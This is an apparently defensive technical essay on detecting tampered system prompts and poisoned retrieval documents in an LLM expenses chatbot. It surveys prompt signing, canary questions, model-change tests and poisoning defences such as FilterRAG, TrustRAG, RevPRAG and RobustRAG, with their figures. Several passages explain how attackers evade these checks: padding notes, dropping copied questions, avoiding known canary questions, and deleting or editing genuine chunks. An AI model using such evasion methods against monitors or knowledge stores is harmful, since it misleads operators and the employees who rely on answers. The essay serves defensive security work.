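*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a system that fingerprints each of a coding agent's instruction files with SHA-256 and blocks the installation of any file that does not match. The system also stamps its list of approved files using HMAC, which creates and checks stamps with the same secret key, so anyone who can read the key can forge a stamp. Madatha claims only that the stamps reveal accidental or automated corruption. A chatbot that has to withstand intruders needs separate private and public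 keys. *A2AS* (2025) proposes a similar check on each prompt just before the model processes it, with the option to reject and log any that fail.

Madatha tested his system by deliberately introducing violations. This confirmed that the checks work as designed, but not that they help a working company. He also surveyed 10,008 public code repositories and found that about 10% of the agents' instruction files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and 58% had only one recorded version. When people copy instructions without noting their origin, nobody can tell which version is approved, and an operator has to settle that before signing anything.

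Comparing versions by similarity is no substitute for an exact check. Madatha's system also measures changes in a prompt with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two versions share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the approved prompt contains 500 distinct words and the intruder's sentence adds five new ones, the similarity is 500/505, or 99%. That is reasonable for Madatha's purpose of measuring cosmetic edits, but a threshold that allows them would also allow the false limit.

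If the operator signs only the prompt's text, an intruder could restore an older approved prompt with its valid signature, perhaps one with a travel rule that no longer applies. They could also copy in the signed prompt of a different assistant. To prevent this, the operator can sign the assistant's name, the version number and the text together, and have the application reject any version older than the latest one it has accepted. The same signature should also cover the settings, because changing the model address or retrieval filter can do as much harm as changing the prompt. The public key has to be stored outside the database, because otherwise the intruder could replace it with their own.

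### Where signing does not help

The signature shows that the text went through the approval process. It is still valid if the approvers made a mistake. xAI itself released the update that led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025, so a signed version would presumably have passed every check. An intruder who steals an approver's login can also get a valid signature.

Signing also works poorly for prompts that the application assembles for each request. Many applications insert the date, the user's name and department, or figures from other tables. The finished text exists for only one request, so nobody can have approved it beforehand. The operator can sign a template with gaps for these values, but the signature doesn't cover the values themselves. If the expenses assistant's template has a gap for the current approval limit, an attacker can change that number without touching the template.

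*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes a partial solution for agents that write new prompts from old ones. Each new prompt carries its parent's signature and can add restrictions but never remove any. An operator can trace a prompt back to its origin and be confident that it grants no extra powers. This helps against an injected instruction to send money, but it does not show whether an inserted figure of 5,000 euros is correct.

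Prompt signing is older than the current tools, and the term has more than one meaning. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023) uses digital signatures to detect whether an application has altered a user's message on its way to the model. A separate program checks the signatures, because a language model cannot verify them itself. *Signed-Prompt* (2024) instead rewrites authorised commands in a special form and adjusts the model to follow only commands in that form. If an application marked everything in its system-prompt row as authorised, it would also mark the sentence the intruder had added there.

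### Canary questions and their arithmetic

Checks on the store can miss a fault elsewhere, such as a server that still holds an old tampered copy. Operators can test the whole system from the outside with canary questions, which are fixed questions asked repeatedly so that a change in the answers reveals a change in the system. *PRISM* (2026) runs a full set of tests against a deployed prompt every day, to catch changes within 24 hours. When a test that used to pass fails, it drafts a repaired prompt for the operator to review. That makes sense if the model has changed, but it would be the wrong response to tampering because the repair would start from the intruder's text.

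The choice of questions matters more than how often the operator asks them. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses ten simple factual questions, including one about the capital of France, to look for models with hidden malicious behaviour. A chatbot whose prompt contained a false travel limit would still answer all ten correctly. The paper also compares answers by similarity in meaning, which suits general questions but could easily miss an extra zero. For the approval limit, a program should extract the figure and check that it exactly matches the correct one.

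The formula for repeated injection attempts also gives the chance of detection. If an alteration shows on a share *p* of questions, and the operator draws *n* questions independently from those users ask, at least one reveals it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Share of questions affected | 100 questions | 300 questions | Questions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | 59 |
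| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

A 95% chance of detecting an edit requires roughly 3 divided by *p* random questions. In the earlier example of a careful edit, five of the assistant's 1,000 daily questions concerned the approval limit, so *p* was 0.5%. Testing 100 random questions would detect that edit 39% of the time, and testing 300 would detect it 78% of the time.

These figures assume new questions each time. If none of 100 fixed questions touches the altered topic, the same 100 will miss it every time. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update of a system on both a permanent set of questions and a fresh one. The fresh questions have no earlier answers to compare with, so someone has to know the right answers.

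*RADE* also proposes a simple measure of how much two versions differ, the share of requests on which they choose a different type of outcome:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\bigr]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version *t* does with request *x*, such as answer it, decline it or pass it to a person. *D* would expose a prompt that made the expenses assistant stop sending tax questions to the finance department. It would not detect an assistant that answers 5,000 euros instead of 500, because the action is still to answer. *RADE* acknowledges this limit and recommends also scoring the answers for correctness.

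A narrow edit on an untested topic escapes entirely, however many canary questions the operator asks about other things. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, define the attack in a way that makes this plain. With $s^t$ for the original prompt and $s^p$ for the poisoned one, they require only that some non-empty set of questions *X* exists for which:

$$f_M(s^p,x)\neq f_M(s^t,x)\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

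The set can contain a single question, so the operator should write a canary question for each fact whose falsification would be expensive, instead of sampling at random. Here, one question about the travel limit would be more likely to catch the edit than 300 random ones, unless the edit also depends on something else, such as the employee's department. An attacker who can read the list of canary questions can write an edit that avoids them, so the list should not be stored in the chatbot's database.

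### Why harmless variation causes false alarms

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two answers to the same question can differ even when nobody has changed anything. Answers can still vary with this randomness turned down to zero, because the rounding of numbers can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time, and a provider may send successive requests to different hardware.

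The detection formula applies to false alarms too. Suppose the chatbot gets 300 canary questions a day, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmless answer that the checking program marks as wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 26% a day, or about 95 days with an alarm each year. If the chance per question were one in a hundred, 95% of days would have a false alarm, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

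An operator can reduce false alarms by asking a failed question twice more and acting only if all three answers are wrong. If harmless failures have a probability of 1% and occur independently, three in a row have a probability of one in a million. But if a real edit changes the answer only half the time, all three answers will be wrong only one time in eight. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, a field of statistics about detecting when a process has shifted. With its methods, requiring more evidence before acting reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real tampering.

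### Detecting a changed model from its outputs

Most research on detecting silent changes is about customers who rent a model from a provider and want to know whether the provider has replaced it, trained it further or compressed it to save money. The methods compare many answers statistically, so nobody needs to know the right answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one batch of answers from a trusted source and another from the service. They then measure how far apart the two batches are:

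$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,[k(y,y')]_{y,y'\sim P}+\mathbb{E}\,[k(y,y')]_{y,y'\sim Q}-2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(y,y')]_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}$$

*P* and *Q* are the two sources, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If the sources are identical, answers from one match answers from the other as often as they match each other, so the result is near zero. With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected about three-quarters of the compressed or watermarked models. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services as different from the models Meta had released. A 5% rate is normal in research, but an operator who ran the test daily would get about 18 false alarms a year.

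Later work was less favourable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power stayed below 20% for smaller compressed models, and that differences in the software running a model could produce large distances even at a reputable provider.

Log probabilities contain more information than the words of an answer. Before it picks a token, a model gives every possible token a probability, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", requests one token and averages each token's log probability over ten requests. It then tests whether these averages differ from an earlier set by more than chance would produce. On 290 slightly altered models, the method scored an AUC of 0.915, while Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. AUC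 is the probability that a test ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year. Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects changes using only the text a model returns. The method searches for prompts at which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied, because a tiny change in the model will break the tie. If the two tokens are equally likely, three requests will all return the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, which would look like a broken tie even though nothing had changed. Averaging over five such prompts, with three requests each, reduces this problem, and the paper reports an AUC of 0.9. Daily checks of 53 commercial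 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model, which is better confirmation than most of this research has.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per test and adds up the evidence over time. It detected a change of model, version, software or compression at the next hourly test, but took 18 tests to detect a small change in the randomness setting. In live monitoring, one provider's service triggered an alarm nearly every time, and another provider confirmed that an alarm coincided with a switch of hardware. An operator using the monitor to look for tampering would have had to investigate all of these alarms.

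### Tests on changed system prompts

Both of Chauvin's teams cite Grok's altered prompts as one reason for their work, and Leshin and colleagues list system prompts among the possible causes of a change. But their main experiments change the model, its software or its randomness setting, not the system prompt.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) added one of three hidden jailbreak prompts to two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their test asks the service 100 ordinary questions once each, and asks a trusted local copy of the model each question 100 times. It scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the local copy, then ranks the service's answer to each question among the local copy's 100 answers. If nothing has changed, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest.

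Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by the altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. The averages were between 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for Gao and colleagues' method. When only the type of graphics processor differed, the test raised an alarm 6% to 9% of the time.

Statistical tests can therefore detect a changed system prompt, but the jailbreak prompts gave the model a new persona that probably affected nearly every reply. The travel edit affects only one question in 200. In 61% of tests with 100 random questions, none would concern the approval limit, so there would be no false answer to detect. Zhu and colleagues' method also needs a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models such as OpenAI's.

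| Method | Requests to the service per test | Reported result | Changed system prompts in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | 77.4% median power at 5% false alarms | No |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | AUC 0.915 | No |
| Near-tied prompts | 15 | AUC 0.9 | No |
| Leshin and colleagues | 800 | Four of five changes found at the next test | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Average power 0.86–0.90 | Yes, three jailbreak prompts |

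Log probabilities might work better for detecting narrow edits, because the model reads the whole system prompt before every answer. An added sentence about travel may slightly shift the probabilities even when the user types "x". If so, the operator would not need to guess the topic of the edit. An experiment would be easy to run, but until someone reports one, this is only a plausible guess. The method would also react to every approved edit and to any change to a date in the prompt, and the operator would have to send the requests through the application so that they include the stored prompt.

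An operator who can read the stored prompt can check it exactly, which takes less work and is far more reliable than any of these tests. The tests are most useful to outsiders and to operators who suspect that the model itself has been changed.

### Published prompts and user reports

Publishing the system prompt, as xAI promised to do, lets outsiders object to bad instructions that the company has approved, but the published copy may not include an unauthorised edit. Asking the chatbot for its prompt worked with Grok in February 2025, but this is also an unreliable way to detect such edits, because an intruder can add an instruction telling the chatbot to recite the old prompt.

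User reports need no preparation, and they exposed Grok's off-topic replies within hours, but they work much less well when the change is subtle. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) says that developers noticed GPT-4 following instructions differently in March 2023, and that their forum posts revealed the change after about 168 hours. That is exactly a week, so it looks like a rough estimate. In a better-documented case, faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note that these faults affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak. If people can overlook a fault that common, an operator shouldn't expect them to find a false travel limit in one answer out of 200.

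Reports are still worth collecting in one place because a single report proves little. If three employees question the approval limit in a week, the operator has a reason to check the stored prompt against the approved one.

### Restoring the prompt and finding the false answers

Before restoring anything, the operator should save a copy of the altered row, because it shows which answers to look for. They must also close the route the intruder used and replace any exposed passwords and keys, or the false sentence may return within minutes. Then they can restore the last approved version from a copy the intruder could not reach, and check the department versions, settings, accounts and permissions in the same way. Restarting the servers clears any temporary copies of the tampered prompt.

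The assistant now gives the right limit, but employees may still be acting on the wrong one. Wharton's article on the Lilli and Sears cases advises companies to ask after an incident whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether its earlier outputs need rechecking. It does not explain how to find out, and doing so requires records that the operator has kept from the start.

The most useful record is a hash of the system prompt and settings, stored with each answer. The operator can then list every answer that the tampered version produced, including those from servers that loaded it late. Without these hashes, the operator has to estimate from the audit log when the tampered version was in use, and add the time that temporary copies can last. If there is no log either, every answer since the last successful integrity check is suspect, a period of about a day if checks run daily.

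Suppose the careful edit lasted ten days and the assistant gave 10,000 answers, 50 of them based on the false limit. The operator knows the subject of the intruder's sentence, so they can find most of the 50 by searching for "5,000" and for questions about approval. The search may miss a reply such as "yes, you can book that flight yourself", which follows from the false limit without mentioning it. To find such replies, the operator can put all 10,000 questions to the restored assistant and compare the answers. If 1% of the unaffected answers differ for harmless reasons, a person has to read about 150 pairs instead of 10,000.

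The false answers may also remain in open conversations, memories and cached answers. The operator needs to correct or delete them, then tell the affected employees and the people who approve their claims.

All of this requires saved conversations, which are a risk. Wharton points out that logging every interaction made the Sears exposure worse. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping conversations for a limited time, in a store that the chatbot's ordinary account cannot read in bulk. They should be kept for longer than tampering is likely to go unnoticed, so an operator who checks the prompt every day can delete them much sooner than one who waits for complaints.

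## Detecting poisoned documents

An operator can compare the expenses assistant's system prompt with an approved copy, because there is one prompt and it rarely changes. The 20,000 chunks are harder to check because many employees contribute documents, some documents change every week, and nobody has approved each passage. Most research on poisoned documents therefore focuses on properties that distinguish the poisoned text, such as its wording or its effect on the model.

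A detector's performance is described by its detection rate, the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of genuine items it flags. Many papers report only how often the attack still succeeds with the defence on, and give neither rate.

### Checks before a document enters the store

A source record shows who uploaded a document, when, from which file and with whose approval. If the software copies this record onto every chunk of the document, the operator can set a rule that only the finance department's documents may be used to answer questions about approval limits. If an employee outside finance uploads a note with a false limit, the search skips it for those questions, even if nobody has noticed that the limit is false.

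The rule depends on permissions, which the search software may not enforce. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriShieldRAG* that FAISS, a widely used library for searching embeddings, does not track who owns a document or who may write one, so the surrounding application has to. The rule also fails if the attacker has a finance employee's login or can edit the source records.

Scanning can help detect documents that contain text a reader cannot see, such as white letters on a white page, or instructions addressed to an AI system. The scanner should read the text extracted from the file, because attackers can also exploit the extraction step. Torres and colleagues found with planted emails that a plain false statement gives such a scanner little to detect.

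Filters that look for odd writing do no better. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled text scores high, but poisoned passages usually come from a language model and read smoothly. Mohanty and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.25 and 0.12 for perplexity filters on two collections. Both are worse than guessing, which means the filters tended to rank genuine passages as more suspicious than poisoned ones. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also found these filters ineffective. Removing exact duplicates doesn't help, because the attacker's model words each passage a little differently.

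Mohanty and colleagues built an entry check that looks for repetitive wording and for embeddings far from the rest of the collection. It also adds penalty points: 0.4 for a short document with a question-like sentence, 0.5 for the exact wording of the target question, and 0.3 for phrases such as "verified records". It blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more. The exact-wording check requires a list of likely questions, because documents arrive before users ask their questions.

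The team then tried to evade its own check by leaving out the copied question and giving each document a plausible title, without changing the false passage. The score fell from 0.5 to 0, and all 500 documents tested passed the check.

### Overlap between the text and the question

A filter that runs after the search can use the question and has only a few texts to examine. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the fact that a PoisonedRAG text has to match the question and support the false answer in very few words, so an unusually high share of its words come from the question and the false answer.

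Their filter, FilterRAG, gives the question *q* and one retrieved text *d* to a small language model, which writes the answer *a* that the text suggests. The filter then calculates:

$$\text{density}(d)=\frac{\sum_{w\,\in\,(q\,\oplus\,a)\,\cap\,d}\text{Freq}(w,d)}{\text{UniqueWords}(d)}$$

The numerator is the number of times *d* uses a word that matches, or is similar in meaning to, a word in the question or the answer. The denominator is the number of different words in *d*. The filter discards any text that scores 0.2 or more. For example, a poisoned note with 12 matching occurrences and 30 different words scores 0.4, so the filter discards it. A page of the genuine policy with 10 matching occurrences and 100 different words scores 0.1, so the filter keeps it.

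In the tests, each search returned two poisoned and two genuine texts, and the filter chose up to two to pass on. The table shows the effect of the threshold on MS-MARCO with GPT-4:

| Threshold | Poison left in the final texts | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 20% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 54% | 28% |

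With no poisoned texts in the database and no filter, GPT-4 answered 85% of the questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 5%. A threshold of 0.2 therefore comes close to undoing the attack. Edemacu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but they attribute the low accuracy at a threshold of 0.1 to the filter removing genuine texts.

The other version, ML-FilterRAG, feeds the density and three further measurements to a trained classifier, so nobody has to choose a density threshold. On the same collection, it left 4.5% poison, attacks succeeded 6% of the time, and 85% of answers were correct. The team trained the classifier on labelled examples of the same attack it later had to detect, and tested both filters only on PoisonedRAG.

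Padding would probably defeat the density filter. If the attacker adds 40 unrelated words to the 30-word note, its score falls from 0.4 to 12/70, or 0.17, and it passes. The padding may also make the note less similar to the question, so the attacker has to balance the two effects.

The filter can also remove genuine text. The genuine sentence "Trips need a manager's approval above 500 euros" has eight different words. At least three of them, "approval", "500" and "euros", match the question or its answer, so the sentence scores at least 3/8, or about 0.38. A company handbook that states its rules briefly and clearly can therefore score much like a poisoned document.

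### Clusters of similar texts

Five texts that an attacker writes to support one false answer to one question have similar embeddings. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to find them. It splits the retrieved texts into two groups with K-means, a standard method that puts each embedding in the group whose average is nearest, and treats a very tight group as suspicious. Before dropping the group, it also checks how much wording the texts share in the same order, so that it does not discard a genuine text whose embedding is close to that of a single poisoned one.

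The language model then writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining texts and answers from whichever source seems more reliable. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Poisoned share of the retrieved texts | No defence | Clustering only | Clustering and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
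| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering works well against several poisoned texts but poorly against attacks like CorruptRAG that need only one, because a single text has nothing to form a cluster with. The comparison with the model's own knowledge prevents the false answer on most of the questions CorruptRAG targets, but Llama could answer 70% of them correctly without any documents, so its own knowledge often contradicted the false text.

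*CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a collection about fictional events whose questions a model can't answer from its training data. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and correct answers fell from 29% to 6%. Questions about a company's internal rules, such as the expenses assistant's travel limit, are much closer to NeoQA than to Natural Questions because a model can't answer them from its training data either. The last column of the table is therefore a poor guide to how TrustRAG would do on them.

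Clustering also raises false alarms on ordinary collections. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* found that TrustRAG marked many genuine texts as poisoned on the three collections that most of these papers use. *GuardRAG* (2026), a later clustering defence, reports that genuine documents can look like coordinated poison when they closely agree. This conflicts with the advice to state an important fact in several documents. If the travel policy, the staff handbook and the FAQ page all give the limit in nearly the same words, they form the kind of tight group that a clustering filter removes.

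### Reading the model's activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) classifies a model's answer as correct or poisoned using the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text. It uses the activations at the last token of the input, just before the model begins its answer.

They train a neural network on examples in groups of three: two of the same kind, $x_a$ and $x_p$, and one of the other kind, $x_n$. Training reduces this loss:

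$$L=\max\bigl(\text{Dist}(x_a,x_p)-\text{Dist}(x_a,x_n)+\text{margin},\;0\bigr)$$

During training, the loss for an example reaches zero once it is closer to an example of its own kind than to one of the other kind by at least a set margin. RevPRAG then gives a new answer the label of the nearest of 100 labelled examples.

The table compares RevPRAG with a RoBERTa classifier, a small language model that judges the retrieved texts and ignores the activations. The chatbot's model was Llama 3 8B:

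| Collection | RevPRAG: detected | RevPRAG: false alarms | RoBERTa: detected | RoBERTa: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 98.6% | 0.9% | 97.7% | 6.3% |
| HotpotQA | 97.3% | 1.7% | 95.6% | 1.8% |
| MS-MARCO | 97.8% | 1.1% | 94.6% | 7.0% |

RevPRAG mainly reduces false alarms. A classifier that sees only the text already catches about 95% or more of the poison, which suggests that the poisoned passages in these tests were fairly easy to recognise. With other models, RevPRAG's false-alarm rate on the same collections ranged from 0.1% to 7%. It still detected 97% to 99% of the poisoned answers when only one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned, so it did not need a cluster of poisoned texts.

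Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a burden when poison is rare. If a share π of the answers is false, the probability that an alarm is real is:

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{detection}}{\pi\cdot\text{detection}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false alarms}}$$

Suppose five of the assistant's 1,000 daily answers give the false limit, and the detector catches 98% of poisoned answers but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector would raise about 15 alarms a day, a third of them real. On a day without an attack, it would raise about ten, all false. One person could review 15 answers a day, but at the same error rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would produce about 10,000 false alarms, too many for one person to review.

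The method requires access to the model's internal activations, which providers of closed models do not give their customers, though a provider could run the detector itself. Tan and colleagues tried three ways of generating poisoned texts, none designed to evade the classifier. They also used public questions, where a false passage often contradicts something the model learned in training. If the activations partly reflect that contradiction, the detector would work less well on facts the model never learned, such as a company's travel limit.

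### RobustRAG: one answer per chunk

RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), limits the damage a poisoned chunk can do without trying to identify it. The application sends the question to the model once for each chunk, attaching only that chunk. The model answers from the chunk or replies that it can't answer, and the application combines the answers. A poisoned chunk can therefore spoil at most one of these answers. CorruptRAG's claim that the other documents are out of date loses its effect, because the model never receives that claim alongside them.

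For multiple-choice questions, the application takes a majority vote, and this permits a certificate, a proof that no attacker of a given strength can change the result. Suppose the attacker controls *k′* of the *k* chunks. Let $v_1$ be the number of votes that the remaining genuine chunks give the leading answer, and $v_2$ the number they give the runner-up. The leading answer is certain to win if:

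$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

The attacker can add at most *k′* votes to the runner-up, too few to catch up. This holds whatever the poisoned chunks contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Take the expenses assistant with *k* = 5, and suppose that every genuine chunk it retrieves states the 500-euro limit:

| Poisoned chunks | Votes for 500 | Votes for 5,000 | Certificate | Result |
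|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 − 0 > 1, so it holds | 500 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 − 0 > 2, so it holds | 500 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 − 0 is less than 3, so it fails | 5,000 |

With three poisoned chunks, the vote works exactly as designed and elects the false limit.

The earlier example was less favourable. Four of its five chunks were genuine, but only one stated the limit. The other three concerned flights, receipts and trips abroad, so the model replies to those that it doesn't know. The poisoned chunk then ties the vote at one each, and the certificate fails because 1 − 0 is not greater than 1.

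Free-text answers need a different way of counting, since "500 euros" and "the limit is 500" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then writes the final reply from the remaining keywords, without any chunks. The minimum count is:

$$\mu=\min(\alpha n,\;\beta)$$

Here *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and the defaults for short answers are α = 0.2 and β = 3. In the tied example, *n* is 2 and μ is 0.4, so "500" and "5,000" both survive, and the model has to pick one without evidence for either. For longer texts, another version adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token when it reads each chunk. No probability exceeds 1, so a single poisoned chunk can shift the total only slightly.

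When one of ten retrieved passages was poisoned, Xiang and colleagues could certify correct answers to 69–71% of the multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of the short-answer ones. Their defense cut the success rate of two actual attacks from as much as 97% to 15% or less. When five of the ten passages were poisoned, the researchers could not certify any answers.

The certificate measures a defence under laboratory conditions. An operator would not need it if they already had the correct answers and a set of passages known to be genuine, both of which are required to compute it.

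### How small a minority has to be

*TriShieldRAG* also uses a vote, but among three language models from different companies. All three read the same retrieved texts, and the application accepts an answer that two of them share. When poison filled the retrieved texts, the attack succeeded on almost 99% of questions, and the models agreed with one another 96% of the time because they had read the same false passages. RobustRAG's votes are more informative because each is based on separate evidence.

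Before the vote, Mohanty and colleagues rank the retrieved texts by a trust score and drop those below 0.35:

$$\text{trust}(d)=0.45\,\text{source}(d)+0.35\,\text{consistency}(d)+0.20\,\text{relevance}(d)$$

Consistency measures how far the words of a text also appear in the other retrieved texts. Poisoned texts repeat the same claim and share a lot of vocabulary, so they became more consistent than genuine texts once they made up 21% of the retrieved texts on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. The team had expected genuine texts to be more consistent as long as they were in the majority, but this held only on MS-MARCO.

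One poisoned chunk in five (20%) is just within the safe range for Natural Questions. The complete defence still let 13% of attacks succeed at that share, and 42% with two poisoned chunks in five. An operator would therefore be wrong to assume that honest texts always win when they outnumber false ones.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Once somebody reports a wrong answer, the operator knows which claim to look for. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), by Mohanty and colleagues, describes RAGForensics, a method that uses that knowledge to find the responsible texts over several rounds, with a language model guiding the search.

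For the expenses assistant, such a search could start from a rejected expense claim. The operator asks the assistant the same question again, gives a language model the retrieved chunks and the false answer about the expense limit, and asks which chunks support that answer. They remove those chunks and repeat the process, because poisoned chunks that ranked below the top *k* may now move up. If *k* is 5 and the attacker planted eight poisoned chunks, one round cannot find them all. The operator stops when none of the retrieved chunks support the false limit.

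The directors' travel policy, with its real limit of 5,000 euros, would also look suspicious, so a person has to check each chunk before deleting it. The search also finds nothing if the attacker has already removed the poisoned text. To guard against that, the application can save the text of the retrieved chunks with each answer, or save their hashes and keep old versions of the documents.

Tracing removes the cause of the error, but too late to help the first employee who gets the wrong limit. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* criticises defences such as rewording the question because they leave the poisoned texts in the store, where they keep influencing answers.

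### The price when nobody is attacking

On almost every day of a chatbot's life, a defence only costs time and removes good evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared several defences on an unpoisoned store with Llama 3.1 8B. InstructRAG tells the model to examine the passages critically, and Astute RAG has it reconcile them with its own knowledge:

| Defence | Correct on Natural Questions | Correct on HotpotQA | Running time on Natural Questions |
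|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% | 1× |
| InstructRAG | 68% | 83% | 1.4× |
| Astute RAG | 75% | 65% | 1.9× |
| RobustRAG | 61% | 54% | 11.7× |
| TrustRAG | 82% | 74% | 2.2× |

RobustRAG loses 17 points on HotpotQA because many of the questions require the model to combine facts from two passages, and RobustRAG shows it only one passage at a time. TrustRAG gains accuracy because it lets the model use its own knowledge, but this feature fails on NeoQA.

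Xiang and colleagues measured much smaller losses of speed and accuracy for RobustRAG. It was 1.2 to 3.7 times slower than ordinary RAG, and its accuracy on their own short-answer questions usually fell only a little, by seven points at worst. Putting three passages in each group removed that loss but weakened the certificate. The two teams presumably ran the separate calls differently, since short calls take far less time in parallel than one after another.

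FilterRAG has a small model answer the question once for each retrieved text. The model vote in *TriShieldRAG* takes up to six calls to large models. RevPRAG's classifier takes about two milliseconds, because the chatbot's model has already computed the activations it uses.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Most detection rates so far come from tests against attackers who did not know that a detector existed. *TriShieldRAG* gives the clearest measurement of how much that knowledge matters. On Natural Questions, the complete defence cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG texts from 79% to 1%. After the formatting change that evaded the entry check, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the same change gave success rates of 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

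Leaving out the copied question lowered the attacker's success rate against the undefended system from 79% to 56%. But the attacker needed only a description of how the check worked, and no special skill. A more capable attacker could presumably do better.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested its own defence, RAGDefender, against attackers who replaced words with synonyms, rephrased sentences or did both, and reports that it held up better than existing defences. But *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that, in one setting with five retrieved texts, attacks on a system with RAGDefender still succeeded on 70% of HotpotQA questions and 33% of Natural Questions. The paper proposes a competing defence, which changes how the model attends to the retrieved texts. This defence did better than an ordinary model against attackers who revised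 their text after seeing the chatbot's reply.

In both papers, the researchers who invented a defence also designed the attacks on it. Zhou and colleagues also designed the tests that varied the style and logic of the poisoned texts, in which TrustRAG kept attack success below 10%. Nasr and colleagues found that such self-tests badly overstated the strength of defences against prompt injection. The same is probably true of defences against poisoning, except for RobustRAG's certificate, which covers every attacker within its limit.

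A comparison of defences can also mislead if it counts only the attacks that still succeed. Dahal and Xiong ran the same questions with and without poison, and with and without each defence. Defences that stopped some attacks also caused the attacker's answer to appear in other replies that had not contained it without the defence. For example, a filter might remove the genuine travel policy by mistake and leave the false note as the only passage about the limit. The ranking of the defences also depended on the scoring method, so a small difference in attack success is not a good reason to choose one defence over another.

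### When the attacker can delete and edit

All these methods assume that the poisoned documents were added to an otherwise trustworthy database. An intruder with full write access can make that assumption false with one or two changes.

**Deleting the genuine chunk** removes the only vote for the correct figure. If the intruder also adds one poisoned chunk, only one chunk in five is false, yet RobustRAG returns 5,000 euros by one vote to none. Clustering doesn't help because a single poisoned chunk doesn't form a cluster, and the model has no knowledge of its own to check the false figure against. A low number of poisoned chunks is therefore not enough, because the useful honest passages have to outnumber the poisoned ones, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge.

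**Editing the genuine chunk** moves a vote from one side to the other. If the genuine chunks originally gave the leading answer $a$ votes and the runner-up $b$, an intruder who edits *m* of them can leave $a-m$ against $b+m$, so the right answer is safe only if:

$$a-b>2m$$

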